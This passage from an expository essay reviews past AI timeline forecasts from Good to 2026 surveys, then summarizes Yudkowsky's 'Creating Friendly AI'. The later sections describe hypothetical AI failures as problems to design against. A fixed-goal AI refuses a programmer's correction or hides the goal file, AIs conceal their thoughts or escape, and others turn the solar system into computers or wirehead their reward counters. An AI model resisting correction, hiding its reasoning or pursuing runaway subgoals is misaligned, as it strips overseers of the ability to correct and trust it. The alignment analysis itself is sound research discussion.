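| Muehlhauser, 2012–13 | Human-level AI | A significant chance this century |
| Bostrom, 2014 (surveys of experts) | A machine that can do most human jobs at least as well as a typical person | 10% by 2022, 50% by 2040, 90% by 2075 |

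Muehlhauser (2016) quotes Good's forecasts in a review of past AI predictions written for the Open Philanthropy Project, a grant-maker. In 1959 Good guessed that a useful artificial brain would take "20 years multiplied or divided by 1 1/2", or 13 to 30 years. This guess assumed that somebody would build one within a hundred years, which he thought only "odds on". In 1962 he named 1978 as the year of the explosion and put the cost at 10^(8.7 ± 1.0) dollars, or about $500 million give or take a factor of ten. By 1970 he expected an ultraintelligent machine in about 1994, plus or minus ten years, which was 15 years later than the central date of his 1959 guess.

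All of Good's dates have passed. Vinge's essay contains two forecasts. He wrote that people would have the means to create superhuman intelligence within thirty years, by 2023, and that he would be surprised if such intelligence appeared before 2005 or after 2030. Only the first deadline has passed, and that forecast is hard to check because people could have the means to create superhuman intelligence without having done so.

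### From the retina to a price curve

Moravec and Kurzweil based their dates on hardware. They estimated how many calculations a brain performs each second, chose a price at which an equally powerful computer would start to matter, and extended the trend in past computing prices to find when such a computer would reach that price.

Moravec (1998), in *When will computer hardware match the human brain?*, starts from the retina, the layer of nerve tissue at the back of the eye. Biologists understand it well, and robot vision programs do some of the same work. It watches about a million small regions of the image for edges and movement, about ten times a second. A well-written program needs about 100 instructions for each detection, so matching the retina takes

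1,000,000 × 10 × 100 = 1 billion instructions a second

or 1,000 MIPS (millions of instructions per second). The brain has about 100,000 times the volume of the retina. Multiplying the two gives 100 trillion (10^14) instructions a second for the whole brain.

The second multiplication is much less reliable than the first. Moravec had used the same figure for the retina in *Mind Children*, but got only 10 trillion for the brain. *Robot Predictions Evolution* (Moravec 2004) explains that he originally scaled up by the number of neurons and later switched to volume, because neurons in the brain tend to be larger than those in the retina. This explanation is puzzling, because his 1998 paper gives the retina 100 million neurons and the brain 100 billion, a ratio of only 1,000, which would make the answer one trillion. Estimates based on the same retina can therefore differ by a factor of a hundred,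 depending on what one scales by.

Moravec offered two checks on his estimate of the brain's computing power. The first uses chess. Deep Blue had the equivalent of 3 million MIPS when it beat Garry Kasparov, about a thirtieth of Moravec's figure for a brain. Moravec found it plausible that Kasparov could apply his brain to chess with an efficiency of one thirtieth, but nobody has measured that efficiency, and one third or one three-hundredth would have sounded just as plausible. The second check uses memory. If each of the brain's 100 trillion synapses stores about a byte, the brain holds 100 million megabytes. Computers have usually had about one megabyte for each MIPS, so this implies about 100 million MIPS, which matches his estimate. This check is a little better, though it assumes that brains and computers have the same ratio of memory to speed.

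The estimate is also for efficient programs that do what brain tissue does. Simulating the tissue itself, as in whole brain emulation, would need far more computing. The estimate allows each neuron 1,000 instructions a second, which Moravec says is probably too few to simulate a cell that can send 1,000 finely timed pulses in that time.

In 1998 the biggest supercomputers were within a factor of a hundred of Moravec's target, and he expected their successors to pass it in about ten years. He did not expect this to produce human-level AI, because he thought nobody would use a $20 million machine to do what any person can do. He instead based his forecast on when that much computing power would cost $1,000.

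In *Rise of the Robots*, a magazine article from about the time of *Robot*, Moravec says a typical personal computer had to become at least a million times more powerful. That is about twenty doublings, so the date depends on how long each doubling takes. He says computing power at a given price doubled every two years at first, every 18 months in the 1980s and every year in the 1990s.

| Doubling time | Time to close a millionfold gap | Date, starting in 1999 | Shift if the brain estimate is wrong by a factor of ten |
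|---|---|---|---|
| 12 months | 20 years | 2019 | 3.3 years |
| 18 months | 30 years | 2029 | 5.0 years |
| 24 months | 40 years | 2039 | 6.6 years |

Moravec wrote that the gap would take "only about 30 or 40 years" to close at the present pace. At the pace he gives for the 1990s, it would have taken 20 years, so he either allowed for a slowdown or left time for something other than hardware.

A tenfold error in the estimate of the brain's computing power moves the date by only three to seven years, because a factor of ten is about 3.3 doublings. Even a thousandfold error moves it by only ten to twenty years. This tolerance for error is the method's main attraction, since nobody knows the brain's computing power to within a factor of ten. Errors in the doubling time or the choice of price move the date more.

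Moravec's own earlier dates illustrate the point about price. In 1974 he estimated that a brain performed the equivalent of a trillion operations a second, and thought that an effort on the scale of the Apollo programme could reach that speed in about ten years by connecting a million of Intel's new chips, for a few billion dollars. In an essay from later in the decade, *Today's Computers, Intelligent Machines and Our Future*, he still thought that the millionfold gap he saw between computers and brains could be closed in ten years. When no such effort appeared, he settled for a supercomputer in about twenty years, and then for a cheap personal computer around 2030. His estimate of the brain's computing power rose a hundredfold between 1974 and 1998, which accounts for about 13 years of delay at two years per doubling. The date slipped by more than forty years, mostly because he stopped expecting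 anybody to pay billions.

In *Mind Children*, Moravec expected a $10 million supercomputer to perform 10 trillion operations a second before 2010, and a $1,000 computer to match it by 2030. People still argue about whether he was forecasting machines with human abilities or only the hardware for them. The Social Science Research Council lists the book with a prediction of "human equivalence" within forty years, in perception and action as well as reasoning. The passage with the dates is about computing power, but Moravec also expected machines to surpass people in every important way within about fifty years. In *Robot* he was more explicit, predicting human-level intelligence by 2040 and machines that surpass people by 2050.

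### Whether the hardware dates came true

Moravec's hardware forecasts were very good. In 2003 Virginia Tech connected 1,100 Macintosh computers for about six million dollars, and Moravec reports that together they ran at over 10 trillion operations a second, well ahead of his 2010 deadline. His forecast for personal computers has held up about as well. Nvidia's RTX 5090 graphics card performs about 105 trillion arithmetic operations a second, and it went on sale in January 2025 for $1,999 (roughly $1,000 in 1998 money). These operations are not quite the general-purpose instructions that Moravec was counting, and the card needs a computer around it, but he had forecast only that personal computers would get there sometime in the 2020s.

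Moravec forecast that abilities would follow hardware because he believed that AI programs improve at about the rate at which researchers get faster computers. He pointed out that one MIPS was enough to follow a white line, 10 MIPS to track complicated patches of grey, and 100 MIPS to follow a road. His adviser John McCarthy, a founder of the field, disagreed. He believed that existing computers were fast enough and that AI needed theoretical breakthroughs, which he jokingly put at two Newtons and three Einsteins.

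Moravec said that if he was wrong, people would find skills that robots still lacked after their computers had become powerful enough. He predicted that by 2010 there would be robots as big as people, with lizard-like minds running at 5,000 MIPS, that could dust, deliver packages and take out the garbage. Ordinary desktop processors were well past 5,000 MIPS by 2010, but no such robots existed. Supercomputers passed his estimate of the human brain's computing power in 2005, and human-level AI did not follow.

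McCarthy was right that something besides speed was missing, but the large neural networks that eventually worked need enormous amounts of computing and would have been useless on a 1970s computer. Moravec also foresaw roughly how AI companies would train and distribute their models. He expected supercomputers at the factory, perhaps a thousand times as powerful as anything in a robot, to learn from large sets of examples under human supervision, so that each customer's copy would be "born" fully educated. Companies have been willing to spend billions of dollars on this, which Moravec had hoped for in 1974 but did not expect in 1998.

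### Kurzweil's law of accelerating returns

Kurzweil counted connections. *The Age of Spiritual Machines* credits the brain with 100 billion neurons, about 1,000 connections for each, and 200 calculations a second in every connection:

10^11 × 10^3 × 200 = 2 × 10^16 calculations a second

This is 200 times Moravec's figure, and yet Kurzweil's date for a personal computer with the power of a brain, 2020, was earlier. He started from special-purpose chips that could do 2 billion connection calculations a second for about $2,000 in 1997, and had them double every twelve months. Twenty-three doublings give

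2 × 10^9 × 2^23 ≈ 1.7 × 10^16

which is close enough. By this standard he was wrong. The 2025 graphics card falls short by a factor of about 190, or between seven and eight doublings, and even if one counts the less precise arithmetic that AI programs often use, it does not get there. Kurzweil had already moved the date once, since *Timeline of AI timelines*, a wiki page that collects such forecasts, has him naming 2023 in 2001.

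Kurzweil thought machines would need software as well as hardware, and he expected the software to come largely from scanning brains and copying how they work. This is one reason he predicted that machines would routinely pass the Turing test in 2029, nine years after he expected sufficient hardware. To pass the test, a machine has to convince judges in a typed conversation that it is a person. In 2002 Kurzweil bet the software entrepreneur Mitchell Kapor $20,000 that a machine would pass by 2029. The terms call for several two-hour interviews, so the forecast is unusually definite.

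*The Singularity Is Near* gets to 2045 by comparing totals. Kurzweil expected $1,000 to buy 10^26 calculations a second by the mid-2040s, and the world to spend about a trillion dollars a year on computing. He rounded the brain to 10^16 calculations a second and the population to 10 billion:

machine intelligence added in a year: 10^26 × (10^12 / 10^3) = 10^35

all human brains: 10^16 × 10^10 = 10^26

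The ratio is a billion, and he defined the singularity as the profound change this would bring about. The argument includes no reason why the change should come at a billion rather than a million, which would be reached ten doublings earlier, so the date depends partly on the choice of threshold.

The 2045 date also requires the doublings to speed up. Going from 2 × 10^16 in 2020 to 10^26 takes about 32 doublings, so each can last only about nine months if they are to fit into 25 years. At a steady twelve months per doubling, the date would be 2052, and at two years it would be 2084.

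Kurzweil expected the acceleration because of his law of accelerating returns. He argued that each stage of an evolutionary process uses the products of the last one to make the next, so important events come closer and closer together. He applied this to the evolution of life, to technology and to computing. He expected Moore's law to end by about 2020 but thought the broader law guaranteed that something else, such as three-dimensional chips, would take over.

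In *The errors, insights and lessons of famous AI predictions*, Armstrong, Sotala and ÓhÉigeartaigh (2014) test Kurzweil's law by imagining that history had gone differently. More meteor impacts could have delayed the evolution of life by millions of years. The ancient Greeks could have started a small industrial revolution, or a worse Black Death could have ruined Europe before the Renaissance. They argue that if a law fixes the pace of all these things, most of what biologists and historians believe about them is wrong, and they note that Kurzweil is neither a biologist nor a historian. They conclude that the law is best seen as "a literary device rather than a valid scientific theory".

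When they restricted Kurzweil's law to computing, it did much better. It is hard to think of a plausible history in which technological civilization continued for the last fifty years and computers did not improve exponentially. The trend had also continued through changes from one kind of hardware to another. They made the same complaint about Hanson's model of economic growth as about Kurzweil's wider law, because farming and industry could easily have started at other times.

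This is a sensible test, and it shows that the growth of computing did not depend on one lucky invention, but not how long that growth will last.

### Why Muehlhauser and Bostrom gave ranges

Later authors mostly gave up on the hardware method. In their 2012 chapter, Muehlhauser and Anna Salamon did not assume that Moore's law would continue. They listed things that could speed AI up, such as more data and better neuroscience, and things that could slow it down. They claimed only that AI had a significant probability of arriving within the century. In *When Will AI Be Created?* (2013), Muehlhauser argued that nobody could be confident that AI would come in the next thirty years, or that it would take more than a hundred.

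A reader who commented on a draft of Muehlhauser and Salamon's chapter could not see how the "significant probability" followed from the considerations they had listed. Strictly, it doesn't, because someone still has to judge how much each accelerator and obstacle matters, and people who agree on the list can judge this very differently. In 2013 Yudkowsky put his median at about 2035 and Shulman's at about 2080, though the two had argued about AI for years and shared most of their assumptions. Yudkowsky added that both had very broad ranges, but that a 45-year gap between two versions of "I don't know" was too large to ignore.

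Bostrom was bolder about dates in his 1998 paper than in *Superintelligence*. In the paper, he made a case for expecting superintelligence in the first third of the twenty-first century, based partly on calculations like Moravec's. In the preface to *Superintelligence*, he writes that the book does not argue that a breakthrough is near or that anyone can predict one precisely, and he considers one only "somewhat likely" this century. The book depends on timing far less than Kurzweil's do, because most of it is about what happens after a breakthrough.

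Bostrom used surveys that he and the philosopher Vincent Müller had carried out in 2012 and 2013. They asked four groups, including people at two conferences and the hundred most-cited authors in AI, when a machine would be able to do most human professions at least as well as a typical person, assuming that science continued without serious disruption. The combined median estimates were a 10 percent chance by 2022, 50 percent by 2040 and 90 percent by 2075. Only about 170 of some 550 people replied, and people who expect AI soon may be more likely to answer questions about it. Bostrom thought that a 10 percent chance of no such machine by 2075, or even by 2100, was too low.

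An earlier survey had found a similar median date for a 50 percent chance and even later dates for a 90 percent chance. According to *Timeline of AI timelines*, people at a 2011 conference organized by Bostrom's institute gave a median of 2050 for the first and dates from about 2100 to 2250 for the second.

### Grading the forecasters

Armstrong and colleagues had a theoretical reason to distrust all of these dates. Experts judge badly without quick feedback, and people who forecast a one-off event like the first human-level AI get almost none. How predictable AI is also depends on the kind of work left. If it needs only "grind", meaning more effort and resources of a familiar sort, then trends may predict it. If it needs insight, forecasting it is like forecasting when somebody will prove the Riemann hypothesis, which mathematicians have been working on since the nineteenth century. Forecasts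 based on Moore's law assume that grind is enough.

To check Kurzweil's record, they split the predictions for 2009 in *The Age of Spiritual Machines* into 172 statements. Nine volunteers each got the statements in a random order and assessed as many as they liked. All of them did at least ten, and one did all 172. Because 2009 was obviously a round ten years from publication, they counted a prediction as true if it had come true by 2011. The volunteers were asked to judge whether a prediction would have been useful to somebody planning ahead in 1999, not whether it looked impressive afterwards.

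| Verdict | Assessments | Share |
|---|---|---|
| True | 146 | 27% |
| Weakly true | 82 | 15% |
| Weakly false | 73 | 14% |
| False | 172 | 32% |
| Could not decide | 58 | 11% |

About 43 percent of the 531 assessments were favourable. One volunteer supplied almost a third of all the assessments, but averaging the volunteers' separate results changed the figures by only about a percentage point. A second group, recruited through a volunteering site, was harsher and judged 57 percent false or weakly false. That test was neither blinded nor randomized.

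Kurzweil reviewed his own predictions and counted 102 of 108 as correct (94 percent) in one version and 127 of 147 (86 percent) in another. He added that even the wrong ones "were not all wrong".

Armstrong and colleagues were impressed by the 43 percent because many of the predictions were quite specific. One was that people would harvest unused computing power across the internet to build virtual supercomputers as powerful as a brain. They were much less impressed by how he scored himself. He gave himself around 90 percent when independent judges gave him less than half, which Armstrong and colleagues took to mean that he was not learning from his mistakes. They therefore recommend trusting his model of continuing exponential trends more than his judgement.

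That seems fair to Kurzweil, but without another forecaster's predictions for 2009, graded in the same way, nobody can say how much of the 43 percent was skill. Most of the statements were also about gadgets and how people would use them, so a good record on portable computers is only slight evidence about 2029. When Armstrong repeated the exercise in 2020 with the book's predictions for 2019, the results were considerably worse, and the volunteers judged more than half of the predictions plainly false.

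Kurzweil was one of five case studies in the 2014 paper, and two of the others show how hard it is to know whom to trust. The researchers who proposed the 1956 AI workshop at Dartmouth College included some of the best-qualified people in the world. They had broken the problem down carefully and built working systems, but they were wildly wrong to think ten people could make a significant advance on it in one summer. Hubert Dreyfus, a philosopher with no background in computing, published an insulting attack on the field in 1965. He was mostly right, especially about how much trouble ambiguity and context would cause, but he went too far in suggesting that digital computers were close to their limit. By any reasonable measure of reliability, people in 1965 should have trusted the experts over him.

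### The collection of 95 predictions

Armstrong and Sotala had also studied AI timelines. Jonathan Wang and Brian Potter, working for MIRI, searched online for AI predictions published between 1950 and 2012 and found 257, of which 95 gave a date for human-level AI. The predicted dates up to 2100 had a standard deviation of 26 years and showed no sign of converging. More than a third were 15 to 25 years after the prediction was made. Expert and non-expert predictions were similar, and both resembled the predictions whose dates had already passed. There was no sign of the Maes–Garreau law, which says that forecasters expect AI to arrive just in time to save them from dying.

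Bostrom thinks forecasters often choose a date about twenty years away because it is near enough to get attention and far enough away for the necessary breakthroughs to seem possible. Good's first guess fits this pattern exactly, but Moravec and Kurzweil forecast dates 30 to 42 years ahead in their books.

Some of these findings turned out to be wrong. Katja Grace of AI Impacts, a group that studies AI forecasting, reported in 2016 that an error in the charts had made expert, non-expert and failed predictions look more alike than they were. Failed predictions are hard to compare fairly with the others in any case, because a long-range forecast made in 1990 could not yet have failed by 2012.

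Muehlhauser found a different problem in his 2016 review, which used a version of the collection that AI Impacts had reduced to 65 forecasts. Five came from the earliest AI scientists, 18 from a close-knit group of futurists who had met on mailing lists in the 1990s, and 23 from interviews that one man, Alexander Kruel, conducted in 2011 and 2012. Together, these make up about 70 percent of the forecasts. The collectors worked for MIRI, which Yudkowsky, one of the 1990s futurists, had co-founded. Collectors from a different social circle, such as machine-learning researchers, might have found quite different forecasts. Muehlhauser, who had been running MIRI himself when he wrote his book, warned against drawing strong conclusions from patterns in the collection.

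His review also found that AI researchers were most optimistic between 1956 and 1973, contrary to the common story that they have always promised human-level machines within a few years. Even some of the famous quotations from that period are unreliable. Herbert Simon wrote in 1960 that machines would, within twenty years, be able to do any work a man can do, but in the same passage he expected people to keep an advantage in jobs that need flexibility or dealing with other people. In 1970 *Life* magazine quoted Marvin Minsky as promising a machine with average human intelligence in three to eight years. Minsky denied having said it, and his denial is believable because the article has many other mistakes, such as calling Turing "Ronald".

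A 1972 survey of 67 British and American computer scientists is a better guide to opinion in the field. Just over a quarter expected adult human-level machines within 20 years, about a third in 20 to 50 years, and 42 percent thought it would take longer. The search behind the collection found only three individual forecasts of human-level AI published between 1971 and 1992. Two were Moravec's, and all three were based on trends in computing power. *Mind Children* therefore revived a question that most of the field had stopped discussing in public.

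Muehlhauser guessed that he might well have believed the optimists at the time after fewer than 15 hours of talking to people like Simon and Minsky, but probably not after more than 40 hours of serious study, especially if he had read Dreyfus. Claude Shannon, the founder of information theory and one of the Dartmouth organizers, had thought in the early 1960s that machines smarter than people were a long way off, so there were sceptics with good arguments. In a companion study of timelines, Muehlhauser suggested forecasting what machines will be able to do rather than how they will do it, because commercial incentives make capabilities easier to predict than methods.

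### The dates in 2026

Forecasters still disagree by decades, partly because they still mean different things by artificial general intelligence (AGI). The Forecasting Research Institute questions a standing panel of experts and a group of "superforecasters", people with excellent records at predicting world events. *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (June 2026) reports their forecasts for a demanding kind of AGI, a system better than a 90th-percentile professional in every mainly non-physical occupation. Assuming such a system arrives before 2100, the median expert said 2050 and the median superforecaster 2047. The median expert gave an 80 percent chance of arrival before 2100, which makes the probability of AGI by 2050 roughly 0.8 × 0.5, or 40 percent. The institute has said that recent benchmark results suggest its median expert substantially underestimates progress.

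In July 2026, forecasters on Metaculus, a site where anybody can submit forecasts, gave much earlier dates. On one question, about 1,800 of them expected "weakly general AI" in August 2028. To qualify, a single system would have to pass a fairly easy Turing test, resolve ambiguous sentences, do well on the mathematics section of an American college entrance exam and learn an old video game. The forecast on a harder question was October 2032. For that question, a system must pass a two-hour Turing test with judges who are trying to identify the machine, get strong results in programming and in exams on many subjects, and have enough robotic skill to assemble a model car from its instructions.

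Kurzweil's date of 2029 was for something like the Turing test in the harder question. The Metaculus forecasters' date is only about three years later, and their question also requires a machine to assemble a model car. Moravec's date of 2040 was for a machine that moves about freely. The institute's definition has no such requirement, yet its experts chose a later date. Both men looked like optimists in 2014, but their dates are now within the range of ordinary opinion. Neither prediction has come true yet, and getting the decade right would not show that their reasoning was correct.

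The AI Futures Project, which publishes detailed scenarios and forecasts, extrapolates a trend as Moravec did, but it uses METR's time horizon instead of computing power per dollar. *Q1 2026 Timelines Update*, by Daniel Kokotajlo, Eli Lifland and Brendan Halstead, puts the horizon's doubling time at 4 to 4.5 months. The best system had reached 16 hours by the spring, seven doublings short of a working year of about 2,000 hours. Simply extrapolating at that rate gives a date in the second half of 2028 for reaching a working year, though this is not the project's own forecast.

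If the right threshold were ten times higher, the date would be only 13 to 15 months later. An error in the threshold therefore changes the date even less on the new curve than it did on Moravec's. But Moravec's curve was based on almost a century of prices, while the fast doubling in METR's figures goes back only to 2024.

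## Friendliness as a design problem in "Creating Friendly AI"

Whenever a superintelligence arrived, its actions would depend on its goals. In *Creating Friendly AI 1.0*, Yudkowsky (2001) tried to work out how programmers could give an AI benevolent goals that would last while it rewrote itself. The project began as a "small subpaper" of a document on AI design. When he announced a draft by email that April, in *"Friendly AI" appears at last!* (2001), he had spent eight months on it, and it was twice as long as the rest of that document.

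Yudkowsky divided the problem into content, acquisition and structure. Content means getting an AI to make a particular decision correctly, acquisition means getting it to learn what is Friendly, and structure means getting it to want to learn. He thought people who drew up lists of rules for AIs were working on content, and that only structure was unique to Friendly AI. Programmers would almost certainly make mistakes, so he wanted an AI that would help find and correct them. As a working version of the content, he proposed that the AI prevent involuntary pain, death and alteration, and otherwise help sentient beings get what they ask for.

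Yudkowsky's assumptions were deliberately harsh. Someone planning a toll bridge's finances should assume that half as many drivers will come as expected, but the engineer should assume ten times as many, most of them in fifteen-ton trucks. Yudkowsky therefore assumes that the AI will go from its takeoff point to superintelligence in weeks or hours, that it could hide its thoughts, that nobody will be able to shut it down, and that its programmers have made fundamental philosophical errors. He also considered a very fast takeoff the most likely outcome.

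### Instincts a machine would not have

A person who is punched in the nose gets a rush of adrenaline, makes fists, and may well punch back without thinking. Yudkowsky suggests that a young AI might conclude only that a fist had hit its nose and that it should not stand there next time. With more experience of people, it might ask whether the punch was necessary, and whether it should punch itself in the nose every so often.

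Punching back would be a remarkable discovery for an AI, because it would have to work out that the attacker meant to cause damage, that the target was "the AI" rather than its nose or its memory chips, and that people throw fewer punches when they expect one in return. People don't need to work this out, because evolution gave them the instinct to retaliate. Such instincts have many interacting parts, and Yudkowsky argues that they would not appear in source code by accident.

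He makes the same argument about selfishness. Natural selection acts mainly on individuals, so it produced minds whose goals centre on themselves. A Friendly AI would have no self-interest to suppress in order to be altruistic. Asked about its own welfare, it might answer, "The welfare of what?" People also evolved to resent low status and want to be chief, since the chief's tribe-mates got less food and worse mates. An AI has no such history, so even one that tried to exterminate humanity, he says, would not make speeches about how humanity's time was over.

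Some readers replied that an AI would find retaliation useful and would therefore turn it into an instinct. Yudkowsky answers that it would gain almost nothing by doing so. Neurons are so slow that a brain has to prepare its responses in advance, whereas a processor is fast enough to work out each time whether retaliating would serve the AI's goals. An instinct might save between 0.01 and 1 percent of the time, but it would make the AI retaliate even when this did harm.

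This is a good argument against the belief that every mind must be selfish, but it depends on how people build the AI. In a footnote, Yudkowsky concedes that a fairly stupid AI might pick up the idea of punching back from human literature, though it might just as easily burst into tears and accuse the attacker of not loving it any more. Today's AI systems are more like the one in the footnote than the one in his main example, because they learn largely from human writing and can pick up human patterns of behaviour without having evolved them.

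Other people suggested being kind to AIs so that they would be kind in return. Yudkowsky thought this would work for a while with any intelligent AI, even one whose goal was to build a 200-foot cheesecake or to exterminate humanity, because an AI benefits from getting along with rough equals. That reason disappears once the AI is so powerful that people can neither help nor hurt it. He wanted benevolence that did not depend on getting something in return, and thought it would be no harder to build.

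### Supergoals and subgoals

In Yudkowsky's design, a supergoal is something the AI values for its own sake, and a subgoal is something it values because it expects it to lead to a supergoal. Friendliness is the only supergoal. The AI calculates the value of everything else from its predictions:

value of a subgoal = chance that it leads to the parent goal × value of the parent goal

In one of his examples, the parent goal is worth 14.81 and an event has an 83 percent chance of bringing it about, so the event is worth 0.83 × 14.81 ≈ 12.29. If the AI learns that the event would not bring about the parent goal, the event loses that value. The AI never has to overrule another goal in favor of Friendliness, because a goal that doesn't serve Friendliness has no value.

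He shows how such a system learns with an AI that wants to make a loud noise. It has a camera, a microphone and a monitor. One stormy night it notices that loud noises follow bright flashes, and it becomes 80 percent confident that flashes cause them. It can make a flash with its monitor. If a noise is worth 100, and flashes would work 95 percent of the time if the theory were right, an attempt is worth

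0.80 × 0.95 × 100 = 76

and costs 1. The AI flashes its monitor, and nothing happens. By Bayes' theorem, the rule for revising probabilities in the light of evidence, its confidence falls to

(0.80 × 0.05) / (0.80 × 0.05 + 0.20) ≈ 17%

A second failure brings it down to about 1 percent. Another attempt would then be worth about 0.94, which is too little to justify it, so the AI stops. It has learned from failure without anything like pain or frustration. An AI that spread value by association would instead have come to value flashes themselves, and might have kept flashing its monitor even though there was no noise.

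Critics worried that an AI built this way would soon give up on behaviors like curiosity, which usually lead nowhere. Yudkowsky's solution is for the programmers to tell the AI in advance that curiosity usually fails but occasionally brings a large benefit. Suppose the AI is 98 percent confident that curiosity brings an enormous benefit about once in a thousand attempts. It would then take 1,694 failures in a row to reduce its confidence to 90 percent.

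Survival is also a subgoal, which a Friendly AI values because it expects to do Friendly things in the future. Another effective AI with the same goals could do those things equally well, even one that had just arrived from the star Aldebaran. As a subgoal, survival loses its value if the AI concludes that it is about to go wrong or that a better successor could take its place. If survival were a supergoal, the AI would keep protecting itself even after it had become dangerous.

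Yudkowsky calls survival a "convergent" subgoal, meaning one that is useful for many different supergoals. Another convergent subgoal is turning all the matter in the solar system, including human bodies, into computers. An AI could do this without hating anyone if more computing would serve its supergoal slightly better and that supergoal gave no weight to what already exists. An AI without evolved motives could therefore still be seriously dangerous.

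### Goals as evidence

Protecting its current supergoals from change is also a convergent subgoal for an AI, and Yudkowsky wanted to avoid it. According to a summary of the document on the Alignment Forum, a website for AI safety research, this subgoal arises when an AI's goals are correct by definition. Any change then conflicts with the current goals, because the changed AI would pursue something else.

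His remedy is "external reference semantics". The AI treats its stated goals as hypotheses about Friendliness, something outside the AI that the programmers are trying to describe. When a programmer writes a goal into the system, the AI learns only that the programmer thinks the goal is right.

Programmers' statements can still carry great weight. Yudkowsky works through a case in which the AI starts out only 10 percent confident that curiosity leads to discoveries. Out of 100,000 possible worlds, curiosity works in 10,000, and in 9,000 of those the programmer says so. It fails in the other 90,000, and in only 9 of those does the programmer mistakenly say that it works. Once the AI hears the statement, its confidence rises to

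9,000 / (9,000 + 9) = 99.9%

The 9 matters most, because a statement is strong evidence if the AI would rarely hear it when it was false. Yudkowsky therefore insists that programmers must never exaggerate to an AI. If one in five of the claims they label "99 percent certain" is wrong, the AI will learn to read "99" as "80".

"Shaper/anchor semantics" gives an AI the reasons behind its goals. According to the Alignment Forum, shapers are what lead people to their moral conclusions, from explicit beliefs such as moral equality to more intuitive ones such as moral symmetry. An AI that has absorbed them can guess how its programmers would answer a new question and notice when one of their answers doesn't fit. Anchors let it discover and absorb principles that the programmers hold without being aware of them. The programmers' motives matter too, because a goal that a programmer is secretly ashamed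 of is, Yudkowsky says, inconsistent with what the programmers have told the AI about good ways to make decisions.

"Causal validity semantics" extends this to the AI's own construction. The AI examines what caused each part of it to be there and whether that was a good reason. It treats even a line of code as only evidence that some programmer thought it should have that line. In Yudkowsky's design, programming in a sudden craving for ice cream should work no better than typing at the console that the AI ought to crave ice cream. According to the Alignment Forum, the AI could also use this method to find mistakes in the concept of shaper/anchor semantics or in the basic architecture of its goal system.

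### A mistyped goal

The simplest example of these last two methods, according to the Alignment Forum, is a programmer correcting a spelling mistake. A programmer at a hospital might mean to give an AI the goal "protect patients" but type "protect patents", then notice the next morning and try to change it.

In a fixed-goal system, protecting patents is now the supergoal. The AI predicts that if it accepts the correction, it will spend its time on patients and protect fewer patents, so it has a reason to refuse the correction or hide the file. This is true even if it understands that she meant "patients", because its goal is to protect patents, not to do what she meant.

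An AI with external reference semantics asks what she was trying to tell it. Suppose, for simplicity, that it considered the two goals equally likely beforehand, and that she makes this typing error one time in a hundred. After the first message it is 99 percent confident in patents. Suppose also that a programmer who had meant patients would notice and send a correction half the time, while one who had really meant patents would send such a correction once in 10,000 times. The odds of patients against patents are then

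(0.01 × 0.5) : (0.99 × 0.0001) ≈ 50 : 1

so the AI is about 98 percent confident that she meant patients, and it accepts the correction as useful news about its goal.

With shapers, the AI might not need the correction. If it knew that she cared about people's health and wishes, it could see that patents were an odd thing for a hospital to protect above all else, and ask her. With causal validity semantics, it could also recognize that a typing error is not a valid reason to have a goal. The same reasoning should apply if she had made the error in the code that handles corrections, as long as enough of the system still worked for the AI to notice.

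### Surviving self-modification

Yudkowsky argues that once an AI can rewrite all of its own code, programmers can't hold it to any rule that it would rather remove. He dismisses as unrealistic Isaac Asimov's laws of robotics, which no robot in the stories can break. If programmers forced an AI to believe that the sky is green, it would eventually examine its beliefs, find the anomaly and correct it. If they then added rules to protect the first rule, and more rules to protect those, they would have to treat every gain in the AI's intelligence as a threat.

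Yudkowsky wanted Friendliness to be like a fast sorting algorithm. If somebody replaced the algorithm with a slower one, the AI would switch it back, and if they also deleted its memory of the faster one, the AI would eventually reinvent it. A feature lasts through many rounds of redesign only if the AI would restore it for reasons of its own, so the programmers have to give the AI their real reasons for making it Friendly.

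"Creating Friendly AI" argues that a Friendly AI's goals will be stable because the AI would use its current goals to judge the consequences of any proposed change to them. It would expect unFriendly goals to produce unFriendly results, so it would not want to adopt them.

This argument seems right, but it requires the AI to predict accurately what a rewrite will do, which a young AI might not manage. It also applies equally to an AI that protects patents, and stability is good only if the goals are good. Yudkowsky's design is supposed to make an AI both stable and correctable by holding constant what its goals refer to while letting the description of it improve.

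He therefore wanted safeguards that the AI itself would support. The main one is a rule never to conceal its actions or thoughts from the programmers. Suppose one in a hundred future versions of the AI will go wrong and want to hide it, while one in a thousand will have a good reason to hide something. Then ten of every eleven versions that want to hide something will have gone wrong. The present AI can see this, so it should help build a recorder that its future self can't tamper with, even though a future self with a good reason to hide something would find it inconvenient.

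Yudkowsky also proposed "wisdom tournaments", in which an AI would work out how it would have behaved with false information, faulty hardware or even an instinct to kill. This would show whether its Friendliness could survive unforeseen problems. He thought the obvious method, running a damaged copy, was vastly unsafe because the copy might try to escape. His best idea was for the AI to imagine the copy's thoughts alongside its own and stop them if they turned hostile, but he was not sure how to solve the problem.

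### Subgoal stomp and wireheading

A "subgoal stomp" happens when an AI pursues a subgoal in a way that defeats the goal it was meant to serve. In Yudkowsky's example, someone asks an AI to solve the Riemann hypothesis, and it turns the solar system into computers to work on the problem, killing everyone, including the person who asked.

One possible cause is that the AI doesn't look far enough ahead. Yudkowsky suggests using checks that take little computation, such as how much matter an action affects, to decide which actions need more thought. Dropping a refrigerator out of a third-storey window deserves more attention than opening a bottle of Coke. The other cause is that a programmer gives the AI one of their own subgoals as a supergoal. The programmer wants a proof, but not badly enough to kill six billion people for it, and this context is lost when the proof becomes an end in itself.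 In a smaller example from Yudkowsky, an AI that values fast traffic for its own sake might run over pedestrians because it had never considered that this was bad.

He was not very worried about the first cause. He argued that an AI clever enough to convert the solar system would be clever enough to notice the side effects, and that programmers would see a hundred innocent mistakes in the laboratory before one that damaged its Friendliness. The second claim is hard to reconcile with his assumption that takeoff might last only hours, which could leave no time for a hundred warnings. He also described a "Nightmare Scenario" in which an innocent error wrecks the goal system when the AI can already hide the damage but cannot yet find and repair it.

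"Wireheading" is a failure in which an AI comes to value a sign of success instead of success itself. It might fill whole solar systems with memory to store an ever larger number in its "pleasure counter". Some critics thought this inevitable because they believed that whatever signals success to a mind must be its real goal. Yudkowsky replies that this argument has no natural stopping point, since if the counter inevitably replaces the goal, the AI's belief about the counter should replace the counter, and so on.

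His better reply is that an AI chooses between futures using the goals it has now. If it pictures a future self with a huge pleasure counter that does nothing for anybody, it should react with "Uh oh" rather than "Oh boy!". This is convincing for an AI whose goals already refer to the outside world, but it doesn't show how to build one. A machine that valued the counter from the start would look forward to that future.

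### Where the first correct pointer comes from

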